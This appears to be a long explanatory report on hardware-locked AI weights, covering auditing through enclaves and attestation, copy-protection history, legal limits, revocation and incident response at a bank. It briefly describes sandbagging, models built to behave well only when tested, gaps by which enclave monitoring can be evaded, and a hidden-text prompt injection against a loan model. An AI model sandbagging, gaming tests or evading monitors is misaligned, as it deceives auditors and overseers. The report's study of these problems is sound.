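How strong a lock needs to be depends on what it protects. Chen's target of six hundred dollars is a sensible barrier against somebody who wants free games, but the barrier would have to be many thousands of times higher against somebody who wants the developer's weights.

### The darknet argument

In 2002, four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman, argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that copy protection could not prevent piracy. They assumed that some fraction of users will always be able to get a copyable version of any widely distributed work, that people will copy things they want if they can, and that fast connections link those people together. If so, a lock that defeats almost everyone still fails, because the first person to break it can supply everyone else. They concluded that sellers should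 compete with pirates on convenience and price, and that stronger locks might drive paying customers away.

Their first assumption is much weaker for AI models. Suppose *n* sites have a locked copy and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a film with 10 million copies and a one-in-a-million chance for each, *P* is over 99.99 per cent. For a model at 20 sites, each with a 1 per cent chance, it is about 18 per cent, which is much lower but still far from safe. At 500 such sites, it would be over 99 per cent. The developer can therefore protect its weights by being selective about customers as well as by improving the lock. However, the formula treats the sites as independent, and a cheap new attack raises *p* at all of them at once.

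The darknet also depends on what Biddle and colleagues called ubiquitous rendering devices, which let nearly everyone play a pirated film. A model with a trillion weights needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who downloaded a stolen copy couldn't run it. This gives a developer some protection against lost sales but less against serious misuse, because a criminal group can rent suitable GPUs by the hour and a state already owns them. Compressing the model would lower the cost further.

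A pirated film, however, saves its viewer a few dollars, while a rival company or government might pay millions for a stolen copy of a leading model. Such a buyer would fund a much more elaborate attack and would have good reason to keep the copy private. The copy might then never reach a darknet or leak publicly, and the developer might never learn of the theft.

A lock that holds for two years could be enough to protect a developer's business, because a model's commercial lead may last only months before competitors catch up. By contrast, a popular film can earn money for decades, so a lock that fails after three years leaves the film unprotected for most of that time. But a model that can help somebody carry out an attack stays dangerous after it stops being profitable, at least until society has prepared for that kind of attack.

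### Trusted computing and the owner override

The Microsoft engineers who doubted copy protection were also working on Palladium, a plan to build something like today's enclaves and attestation into ordinary PCs. Microsoft made it public in June 2002. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed an alliance in 1999 to develop a security chip for the same purpose. They called the idea trusted computing, and it started an argument about who should control a computer after someone buys it.

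Supporters of trusted computing said it would protect passwords and private files from malicious software, and let a company check that an employee's laptop was safe before connecting it to the network. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson replied that it would transfer control of the PC from its owner to software companies and media publishers. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing".

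Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a more precise objection in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He accepted most of the technology, including protected memory and encrypted storage, but opposed attestation in the form the companies proposed because it would let outsiders refuse to deal with a computer unless it ran software they chose. A website could turn away every browser but one, and a program could keep its files unreadable to competing programs. Without attestation, a PC's owner can usually get around such demands by having one program imitate another.

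Schoen proposed an owner override, which would let somebody physically present at the computer make the chip sign a report describing whatever software the owner wanted, true or not. A virus couldn't do this remotely, so attestation would still warn owners if somebody else had altered their machine. An employer could keep the override for the laptops it owned. But nobody could use attestation against the owner's wishes.

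The drawback is that an outsider could no longer rely on any report from a machine whose owner might be lying. This would have made attestation useless for copy protection, which Schoen did not regret, but also for uses many people would welcome. A hospital that rents a cloud server wants proof that the cloud company can't read its patients' records, but the cloud company owns the server and could use the override to fake that proof. The industry did not adopt the override. Microsoft shelved most of Palladium, and the main part that reached customers, in Windows Vista in 2007, was disk encryption tied to the security chip.

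An owner override would let the bank take the weights from its server. The bank could have the chip attest that it was running the approved program, use a different program to collect the key, and copy the model. No developer would release a key on those terms, so the bank's only options are a lock without an override or no locked model. The attacks on attestation have in effect created an override, but only for people who have the skill to carry them out and are willing to break their agreements.

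Schoen's concern about outsiders' demands still applies to an honest bank. The developer decides which measurements the broker accepts, and could use that power for more than preventing theft. It might refuse a key to a server that also ran a competitor's software, or approve only software versions that sent back details of how the bank used the model. The bank can still switch the server out of confidential mode and run something else, so it has more freedom than Schoen feared PC owners would have. But if it needs this particular model, it should negotiate a contract that lists the grounds on which the developer may refuse a key.

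## Auditing a model that is locked to hardware

Suppose the bank has used the locked model for six months when its banking supervisor asks whether the model treats loan applicants fairly. The bank hires an outside auditor. The auditor can't copy the model or read the server's memory, so every test has to go through software the developer has approved. Both the developer and the bank would like a favorable result.

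### Fixing the claim

The claim "the model is fair" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, on the bank's server and with the bank's current instructions, changing an applicant's name from one common in the majority to one common in an ethnic minority raises the refusal rate by no more than one percentage point. The auditor can check this with pairs of loan files that differ only in the name.

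The auditor should register the claim, the measure and the pass mark before seeing any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine the leading AI developers, recommends this. Otherwise an auditor who finds a gap of two points may come under pressure to decide afterwards that three would have been acceptable. The proposal also calls for auditors to choose their own methods and follow up anything unexpected, so an auditor might register the main test and label later ones as exploratory.

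The claim also determines how many tests the auditor needs. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 clean tests, the model could still fail 0.6 per cent of the time, or 600 times a year at a bank that handles 100,000 letters.

### Settling the depth of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with deeper access than the one before. They give only rough estimates of the costs.

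| Level | Main access to the system | Duration and cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, and the power to remove every safeguard | Months, $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
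| 3, high | White-box access to all models, plus training data and continuous monitoring | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, and inspection of weights, chips and buildings | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. At level 4, auditors would start using attestation and would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

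These levels describe audits of whole companies, but the bank's auditor has a narrower job. Black-box access is enough to test the fairness claim, because the auditor only has to compare answers. If the auditor finds a gap, explaining it may require looking inside the model. Testing some other claims requires internal access from the start. For example, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

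The auditor may also need to test a version of the model without safety guardrails, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a way to find out the worst that the model could do. Only the developer, not the bank, would have such a version, so that part of the audit would have to involve the developer's own copy.

### Getting the tests into the enclave

The auditor also needs to keep the loan files used in the test secret, because a developer that saw them could train the next version to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a test environment that stops the developer from watching or influencing the tests, and a promise from the developer not to keep the questions or train on them. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the test files, so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

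The developer has to review the auditor's code, because a testing tool that can read the weights might also export them. The developer must then add the approved program's new measurement to the key broker's list. A fixed test needs this only once, but an investigation may need a new tool every day, and week-long reviews would make the investigation very slow.

White-box work is difficult mainly because of what it would let out of the enclave. Software inside can record the model's intermediate values just as it would on an ordinary server. But a typical step in the model computes *y* = *Wx*, and a tool that gave the auditor *x* and *y* would also give away *W*. If *x* contains *d* numbers, the auditor needs about *d* sufficiently different inputs. Placing those inputs side by side in a table *X*, and the outputs in a table *Y*, gives

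*Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹

For a layer with *d* = 8,192, a plausible width for a large model, about 6,000 words of text might be enough. Rounding would make the result less exact, but a thief could still use a close copy. HDCP's master table had the same weakness.

A cautious developer would therefore let only summaries out. The auditor could train a small classifier inside the enclave to predict an applicant's ethnicity from the model's intermediate values, and take away only the classifier's accuracy. High accuracy would show that the model had picked up the information, but not that the model used it. People who study a model's internals usually look at the raw values, form a guess and look again, which is hard to do through a system that returns one number at a time.

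Exploratory work would often be easier at the developer's offices, on an ordinary server with the same weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work under controlled conditions, or monitored computers that the developer lends to the auditor. The auditor would then use attestation to show that the bank's copy is the same model.

### What NVIDIA's confidential mode disables

Some standard measuring tools stop working in an enclave. A profiler, for example, records which kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) ran and for how long. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still starts in confidential mode but turns off its GPU tracing, because the trace could leak protected data. NVIDIA also restricts precise GPU timing, since small timing differences can reveal secrets. The standard timing function sometimes returned negative durations.

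NVIDIA imposed both restrictions on purpose. Asad and Grunseid worked around them by timing whole runs with an ordinary clock or with a counter on the GPU. To time individual commands, they had to put the GPU in debug mode, which slowed it down. A developer would be unwise to release its key to a GPU in that mode.

These limits do not affect the paired loan files. They matter if the auditor suspects that the server does something undisclosed, such as passing some requests to a second model, because a profiler might reveal this through unexpected kernels or unexplained delays. Without a profiler, the auditor has to read the serving program's source code or run the same program with a harmless substitute model and the protection switched off.

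### Running an attested audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for a three-step audit in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other and neither trusts the company running the machine.

1. **Preparation, which is optional.** The developer sends its encrypted model *M* to an enclave, which makes a smaller version, *M*_q, by storing the weights in fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
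2. **The audit.** A fresh enclave publishes an attestation containing a new public key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then use the key to send in the encrypted model and the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases a single overall score, *R*, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.
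3. **Use.** Another enclave fetches the statement from the log and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Each user then receives a signed statement with every answer, linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can show the statement to a regulator.

In the second step, the auditor checks the attestation much as a key broker would, but against a program the auditor has examined. Schnabl and colleagues omit protection against replayed messages from their description, so a real system would also need a one-time challenge.

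They tested the design on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which had no GPU. They reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight to fit it into the enclave's memory, then ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test; a set of news articles to summarise; and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages that includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

| Set-up | Tokens a second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Quiz accuracy | Toxic answers |
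|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the second row, which used neither a GPU nor an enclave, with the GPU in the last row. Using an enclave multiplies that cost by another 2.2, mostly because it needs a larger machine. At the enclave's 1.84 tokens a second, a million-token test would take more than six days, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU.

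GPU enclaves remove most of this overhead. Asad and Grunseid lost 1 to 3 per cent of normal speed on well-configured servers and 30 to 40 per cent in the worst cases. Schnabl and colleagues had expected that a version using GPU enclaves might have an overhead of about five times, which now looks pessimistic. Asad and Grunseid also ran eight protected GPUs together, which Schnabl and colleagues had written was not possible. The bank's auditor could therefore test the full model on the bank's own server in a reasonable time.

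Testing the full model gives more accurate results and can also help catch a dishonest developer. The first step of the protocol proves that *M*_q came from *M*, but it doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and here *M*_q did noticeably worse on the quiz. Clifford and colleagues' soft locks show that training can make a model work well in one number format and badly in another, so a dishonest developer might be able to train a model that behaves well only in the 4-bit version that the auditor sees.

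The samples were also small. A toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent means 12 answers out of 500, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent, so we can't tell from the table whether the 4-bit and 16-bit models differed in toxicity. The enclave's signature proves that a particular program produced the score from a particular model and set of tests, but not that 500 prompts were enough or that the auditor's loan files resembled real ones.

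Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, which for this prototype means Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. Suppose there are *k* kinds of enclave and each has an independent chance *q* of being broken. If a user demands that all the results agree, a forger has to break every one, but a thief needs to break only one to get the weights:

chance of forgery = *q*ᵏ

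chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 5 per cent, using three kinds of enclave instead of one cuts the chance of forgery from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, but raises the chance of a leak to about 14 per cent, so a developer with valuable weights would probably refuse the change.

### Confirming that the bank runs the tested model

A good score is of little use if the bank's server runs something other than the model that was tested. The enclave therefore has to hash the weights as well as the program, and include both hashes in its signed report. The auditor should also ask for signed hashes of anything else that changes the answers, such as the bank's standing instructions, the safety filters and any small sets of additional weights. Where there is no attestation, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and deployed models,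 which gives a probable match instead of an exact one.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, go further with what they call property attestation. Their enclave signs a statement about an operation: what went in, what came out and how the two are related. For an evaluation, the statement contains

*h*(*M*), *h*(*T*), *h*(*D*), *h*(*s*) and the GPU's own attestation

where *h* is a hash, *M* is the model, *T* is the tokeniser that splits text into pieces, *D* is the test data and *s* is the score. They define similar statements for preparing data, training, fine-tuning, shrinking a model, giving a single answer and holding a conversation.

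The auditor can link these statements into a chain. If the developer fine-tuned the model for banking, the first statement would contain the hash of the fine-tuned model, and the statements for the evaluation and the bank's conversations would contain the same hash. If somebody swapped the model along the way, the hashes would not match. The supervisor could check the chain without seeing the weights.

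Training data is often too large for protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk. The machine's operator could show the enclave one file when it takes the hash and another when it uses the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each record as the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so they multiply the hashes together instead:

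*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

The multiplication is modulo a very large prime, and the order of the factors does not affect the result. Each hash also includes the record's position in the file, so the operator can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 3 without changing *H*.

The test used an Intel server with one H100. Running the MMLU benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73 when the test data was in protected memory, and 8.78 instead of 7.80 when it was on disk. Hashing the 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds, which tripled the time for a single answer but added only 13 per cent to a conversation test with 50 prompts. At the same rate, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour, although software could hash several pieces at once, and a server could limit hashing to when it loads the model.

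Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the logic of their protocol with a formal verification tool but excluded physical attacks. People with access to a server's memory have forged attestations, so the supervisor should trust a report from the bank's own building less than one from a guarded data centre run by someone else.

The deployed model also has to keep matching the audited one. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse if those conditions change materially. Attestation could automate part of this by having the auditor's service withdraw the certificate when the server reports a new hash. The certificate should also specify the chips, because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware.

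### Whether locks make developers more open

Enclaves may give auditors access they would not otherwise get, because a developer that refuses to hand over its weights might still let an outsider's tests run alongside them inside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues argue that this could encourage developers to volunteer for testing before release and to enter regulated markets. They add that it could shift the cost of audits from regulators, often short of money, to developers.

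A little evidence suggests that developers will agree to this. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, a framework from the non-profit OpenMined, on H100 enclaves that protected both sides' secrets. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so it doesn't show that a developer would accept the same for its leading model.

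Whether the argument holds depends on why the developer objects. An enclave helps if the developer fears that an auditor will leak the weights, but not if it fears what the auditor might find. In the second case, the developer even gains a respectable way to obstruct the audit, by rejecting one testing tool after another as a security risk. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, and say that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses without a good reason. The bank could include similar terms in its contract, such as a list of permitted tests and a deadline of ten working days for reviewing new ones.

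The effect on auditing also depends on how the bank would otherwise use the model. An enclave that accepts the auditor's code is better for the auditor than internet-only access to the model, but much worse than open weights, which anyone can examine with any tool and without permission.

### When the law protects the lock

If the developer refuses altogether, an auditor in the United States can't simply break the lock. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which the DMCA added in 1998, bans most attempts to get past a digital lock that keeps people out of a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains. Even if copyright doesn't cover the weights, it covers the human-written serving program, and the same lock protects both.

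Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. In the 2015 round, car owners and researchers asked for permission to get past the locks on vehicle software. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed this in July, fearing that owners would tamper with their emissions controls. In September the agency accused Volkswagen of tampering with the controls on its own cars, using software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In October the Librarian granted exemptions for vehicle repair and security research, but delayed them for a year.

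Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light through road tests rather than through a reading of its code. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company offered other explanations for more than a year, and confessed only when regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. Other researchers later analysed the software and showed how it detected a test. Supporters of the exemptions argued, plausibly, that independent researchers might have caught Volkswagen sooner if the law had let them read the code.

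The engineers needed only black-box access, but they tested the cars under conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. The bank's auditor can do the same by mixing test files with genuine ones so that neither the model nor the serving program can easily tell them apart. Regulators also had the power to keep the cars off the market, which no researcher had.

In 2024 the Copyright Office considered an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections on AI systems to study problems such as bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office rejected the exemption for this "trustworthiness" research. The Office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the main obstacle was companies' control of their online services, where they can close a researcher's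 account, rather than the ban on bypassing protections.

That reasoning suits a cloud chatbot better than it suits the bank. The bank owns its server and keeps it on its own premises, so nobody can cut off its access by closing an account. A lock keeps even a willing bank from examining the model's internals, so a petitioner could cite servers like this one as evidence that the ban itself now obstructs audits.

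The next exemption cycle has already begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has grouped them into ten classes. Its announcement describes only repair, so researchers would have to check the full notice to see whether any class covers AI. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. The exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so even a successful AI petition would not help an auditor for almost a year.

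The existing exemption for good-faith security research is likely to continue. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption might protect an auditor looking for a security flaw in the bank's server, but testing for unfair lending is a different kind of research. An exemption also wouldn't release the bank from a contract that forbids tampering, or oblige the developer to help.

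### The Newag trains

A Polish case shows what outsiders can find when they gain access to a system without the manufacturer's help. In 2022, several trains built by Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them for a regional railway. SPS had followed the manual and found nothing wrong. It hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and analysed the machine code.

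The researchers reported finding hidden conditions that disabled a train. One took effect if the train stood still for too long, as it would during a major service. Another used satellite positioning to check whether the train was at a competitor's workshop. Replacing certain parts could also trigger a lock. They also found an undocumented button sequence in the driver's cab that cleared the lock on some trains. Newag denied installing the locks and sued both SPS and the researchers, alleging copyright infringement among other things.

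European law is somewhat more permissive of such work. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in *Top System* that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate its machine code back into a readable form) to correct errors. The lawsuit shows that researchers can still face years of expense.

An enclave would probably have prevented the discovery. The railway's contractors could read the software on its trains because nothing encrypted it in the computer's memory, whereas the bank cannot read the program inside the enclave, even though it owns the server. If the developer's program contained a rule that slowed the model down whenever the bank also ran a competitor's model, the bank would see only that the model was slow. Any search for such a rule should happen before the bank accepts the approved program, which is another reason to insist on an independent review of the source code.

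### What EU regulators can demand

A regulator with the legal power to demand access to a model doesn't have to break its hardware lock. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a model's developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk that could affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

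Under Article 92, the Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties under the Act.

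The bank's lock would rarely obstruct the Commission, because the Commission would make its request to the developer, which has its own copy of the model. Locking could still be an obstacle if the developer had followed the strictest security advice by keeping the weights unreadable even to its own staff. The Commission's experts would then also need an enclave that accepted their tools, and building one after the request arrived could take months.

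The supervisor can't learn from the developer's copy how the bank uses the model, so it has to get that information from the bank. The Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 74 gives national authorities access to such a system's documentation and training data, and to its source code if other tests prove insufficient. The system's provider has to give them this access. If the bank turned a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring tool, it could count as the provider and have to supply material that only the developer has. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the bank should check when they apply to it. In the meantime, its contract should require the developer to supply whatever a supervisor can lawfully demand.

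## Stopping, patching and investigating a locked model after an incident

Suppose that after eight months, fraudsters discover they can make the model describe an applicant as a safe borrower by adding a sentence to the loan application in tiny white letters that the bank's staff can't see. The flaw affects every other customer of the same model. Somebody has to notice the fraud, decide whether to stop the model, keep the evidence, repair the fault and restart the model. Who can do each of these depends on where the weights are.

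| Stage | Model served from the developer's cloud | Model locked in the bank's enclave | Openly published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer may see the same sentence arriving from several banks | The bank sees only its own files. The developer sees nothing unless software in the enclave reports it | Each user has to notice alone |
| Stop | The developer, quickly and for everyone | The bank, at once. The developer, when the authorisation runs out | Each user can stop one copy. Nobody can stop them all |
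| Keep evidence | The developer holds the logs, and the bank has to ask for them | Whatever the approved program saved before it stopped | Whatever each user chose to record |
| Repair | The developer replaces the model once | The developer approves a fix and the bank installs it | Anyone can fix a copy, and nobody has to |
| Restart | The developer decides | The bank and the developer have to agree | Each user decides |

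### Detecting misuse without reading the prompts

A developer that serves its own model can scan customers' requests for fraud, hacking and other misuse, but many customers dislike this. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

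Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers such customers the opposite arrangement. Its Model Vault service runs a Cohere model on machines reserved for one customer. Since September 16, 2026, Cohere has offered a version in which an enclave covers both the CPU and the GPUs. Cohere says that neither its staff nor the cloud company can read the customer's data. It also plans to publish the serving software so outside auditors can confirm the software doesn't log or export anything.

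A developer that can't read loan files can't spot a sentence hidden in them or see an employee of the customer using the model to write malicious software. Cohere could run an automatic filter inside the enclave, but its staff would learn what the filter caught only if the software sent that information out.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) proposes building the monitoring into the approved program. Every request would pass through safety classifiers, which are small models trained to recognise misuse. A second private system would judge the requests they flagged, so no person would have to read them. The program would also add a summary of its work to a tamper-evident log at regular intervals. Anyone who checked the attestation could confirm, without seeing any prompts, that the monitoring software was present.

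The second system matters because misuse is rare. Suppose the bank makes 100,000 requests a month and ten are misuse. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else would flag nine real cases and about 100 innocent ones. If the program sent all of these to the developer's staff, about 92 per cent of what they read would be ordinary customers' files. If the second system kept 90 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the innocent ones, about eight real cases and one innocent one would remain.

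Monitoring also takes computing power. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own models uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as running them. At that rate, monitoring would take about 1.3 of the bank's eight GPUs, leaving about 6.7 for the model. A bank watching for a few kinds of fraud might need much less.

Gloria Z identifies several gaps in the proposal. A measurement might not cover a setting that turns the classifiers off, and a program that is present when the machine starts might never run. The security firm Trail of Bits found incomplete measurement to be a major source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. The operator could also start a second virtual machine with no monitoring. This last gap is serious for a regulator who wants to know everything a data centre does, but it matters less to the bank's developer, because the key broker would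 not release the key to the second machine.

Someone still has to receive a monitor's alerts. Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, records a risk score for prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. This helps an agency that wants to catch a rogue employee, but it wouldn't stop misuse that the agency's leaders had ordered.

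Nobody would have trained a classifier to look for the fraudsters' sentence before the first case was discovered, so the bank would probably notice the fraud through unpaid loans. The bank could then warn the developer, which could send a new detection rule to every other customer.

### How long a revoked model keeps running

The bank can stop its own server by cutting the power, but it may not want to. Perhaps the developer learned of the flaw from another customer, and the bank either doubts that the flaw is serious or can't process loans without the model. The developer then has to revoke the model's authorisation and wait for it to expire.

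Let *L* be the number of hours for which each authorisation is valid, and *R* the number of hours between renewals. If the developer revokes the model *t* hours after its last renewal, the model can run for another

*L* − *t* hours

Since *t* lies between 0 and *R*, the delay lies between *L* − *R* and *L*. The same formula gives how long the model keeps running if the key broker goes offline. In the worst case, the outage begins just before a renewal is due, leaving *L* − *R* hours.

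| Validity, *L* | Renewal, *R* | Longest a revoked model can run | Average, if revocation comes at a random moment | Broker outage the model is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 60 hours | 48 hours |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 52.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

The broker could also send a signed order to stop, which would work in seconds on an honest bank's server. But a bank that wanted to keep running the model could unplug the connection. The program would then receive nothing, as in an outage, and would run until its authorisation expired, so the developer can rely only on *L*.

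Renewing more often lets the model survive longer outages without lengthening *L*. With *L* at 72 hours and *R* at one hour, the model is sure to survive a 71-hour outage. But the broker has to answer 24 times as many requests as with daily renewal and stay online to do it, which gives intruders more opportunity to attack it.

The best value of *L* depends on which failure costs more. Suppose the broker has two six-hour outages a year, and each hour without the model costs the bank $50,000. With the one-hour authorisation, the bank loses about 5.1 hours each time, or roughly $510,000 a year. The 72-hour authorisation avoids that loss, but it delays revocation by an average of 60 hours. If the developer has to revoke the model once every five years, and a faulty model does $100,000 of damage an hour, that delay costs $1.2 million a year, so the short authorisation is better. If the faulty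 model did only $10,000 of damage an hour, the delay would cost $120,000 a year and the long authorisation would be better. The bank and its supervisor may disagree about *L* even if they accept the same figures, because the bank bears the whole cost of an outage but perhaps only part of the damage.

A developer can stop a model much faster on its own machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards for models from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a halt order stops the model's output within 35 seconds for research jobs. A 72-hour authorisation can take about 7,400 times as long.

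But people also need time to decide whether to stop a model. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aimed in August to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff could not dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. Even with a 35-second switch, about an hour could pass between detection and the stop. A developer that met the same targets before revoking the bank's model would need up to two hours if *L* were one hour, and up to 73 hours if *L* were 72 hours. Shortening *L* from an hour to a minute would save at most 59 minutes, but it would make the model fail whenever the connection dropped briefly.

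### Failing closed in a hospital or a power grid

Under OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a locked model fails closed, meaning it stops if it can't renew its authorisation. If it failed open, it would keep running when the broker didn't respond, so anyone could keep a revoked model running indefinitely by unplugging its network cable. The weights would still be encrypted on the disk and protected in the enclave.

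For a bank, failing closed usually means late loan decisions. But if a hospital uses a locked model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, a broker failure could stop the model while the waiting room is full. If a power company uses one to forecast demand, a storm that damages its lines could also cut its connection to the broker, and the company would lose its forecasts when it needed them most. An attacker could cause the same failure on purpose, and if one broker served hundreds of hospitals, attacking it could stop the model in all of them.

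Failing open is dangerous too if the developer revoked the model for giving wrong answers. A hospital can work without a model's ranking of patients, as hospitals used to, but a ranking that consistently puts heart attack patients last could kill people. Stopping is therefore often the safer failure for a model that only advises staff, provided the staff still know how to do the work themselves. A model that directly operates switches on a power grid should hand control to conventional software or a human operator before it stops, because an abrupt halt could leave a task half finished.

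To reduce the risk of an unnecessary stop, the hospital could ask for a long authorisation, two brokers with separate connections, and an alarm at the first missed renewal. With *L* at 72 hours and *R* at 24, that alarm would give staff 48 hours' warning. The developer could also give the hospital a sealed emergency code that allows one further period of use. This would let the hospital overrule a revocation once, so the developer would have to accept that delay as well.

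No arrangement of brokers helps if the server itself breaks down. A hospital that can't go a night without the model needs a substitute on another machine, perhaps a weaker model with open weights.

### Keeping evidence after the stop

Stopping a locked model can destroy evidence. On an ordinary server, an investigator can copy the working memory before the machine shuts down. In an enclave, a copy of the main memory would be unreadable, and the processor loses the encryption key at shutdown. Under WCM, the program also wipes the model's key when its authorisation lapses. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it can remove traces of an intruder who had taken over the program.

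The loan fraud is easier to investigate because the important evidence is the applications and the model's answers. For each request, the program could save the input, the answer, the time, the settings, the random numbers it used, and the hashes of the program and the weights. The developer could then repeat the request on its own copy of the model, preferably on the same kind of GPU.

These records also have to be hard to alter, because the bank may want to hide how long it ignored the problem. One common method is a hash chain. If *e*ᵢ is the latest entry and *h* is a hash function, the program computes

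*H*ᵢ = *h*(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every later value of *H*. The server could send the latest value to the broker at each renewal, which would give the developer a checkpoint without revealing any loan files. If somebody later altered or deleted an entry, the chain would no longer match the checkpoint. If renewals were daily, the bank could still remove up to a day of recent entries before a checkpoint covered them. The checkpoint also could not restore a deleted file, so an outside body such as the supervisor should hold an encrypted copy of the records.

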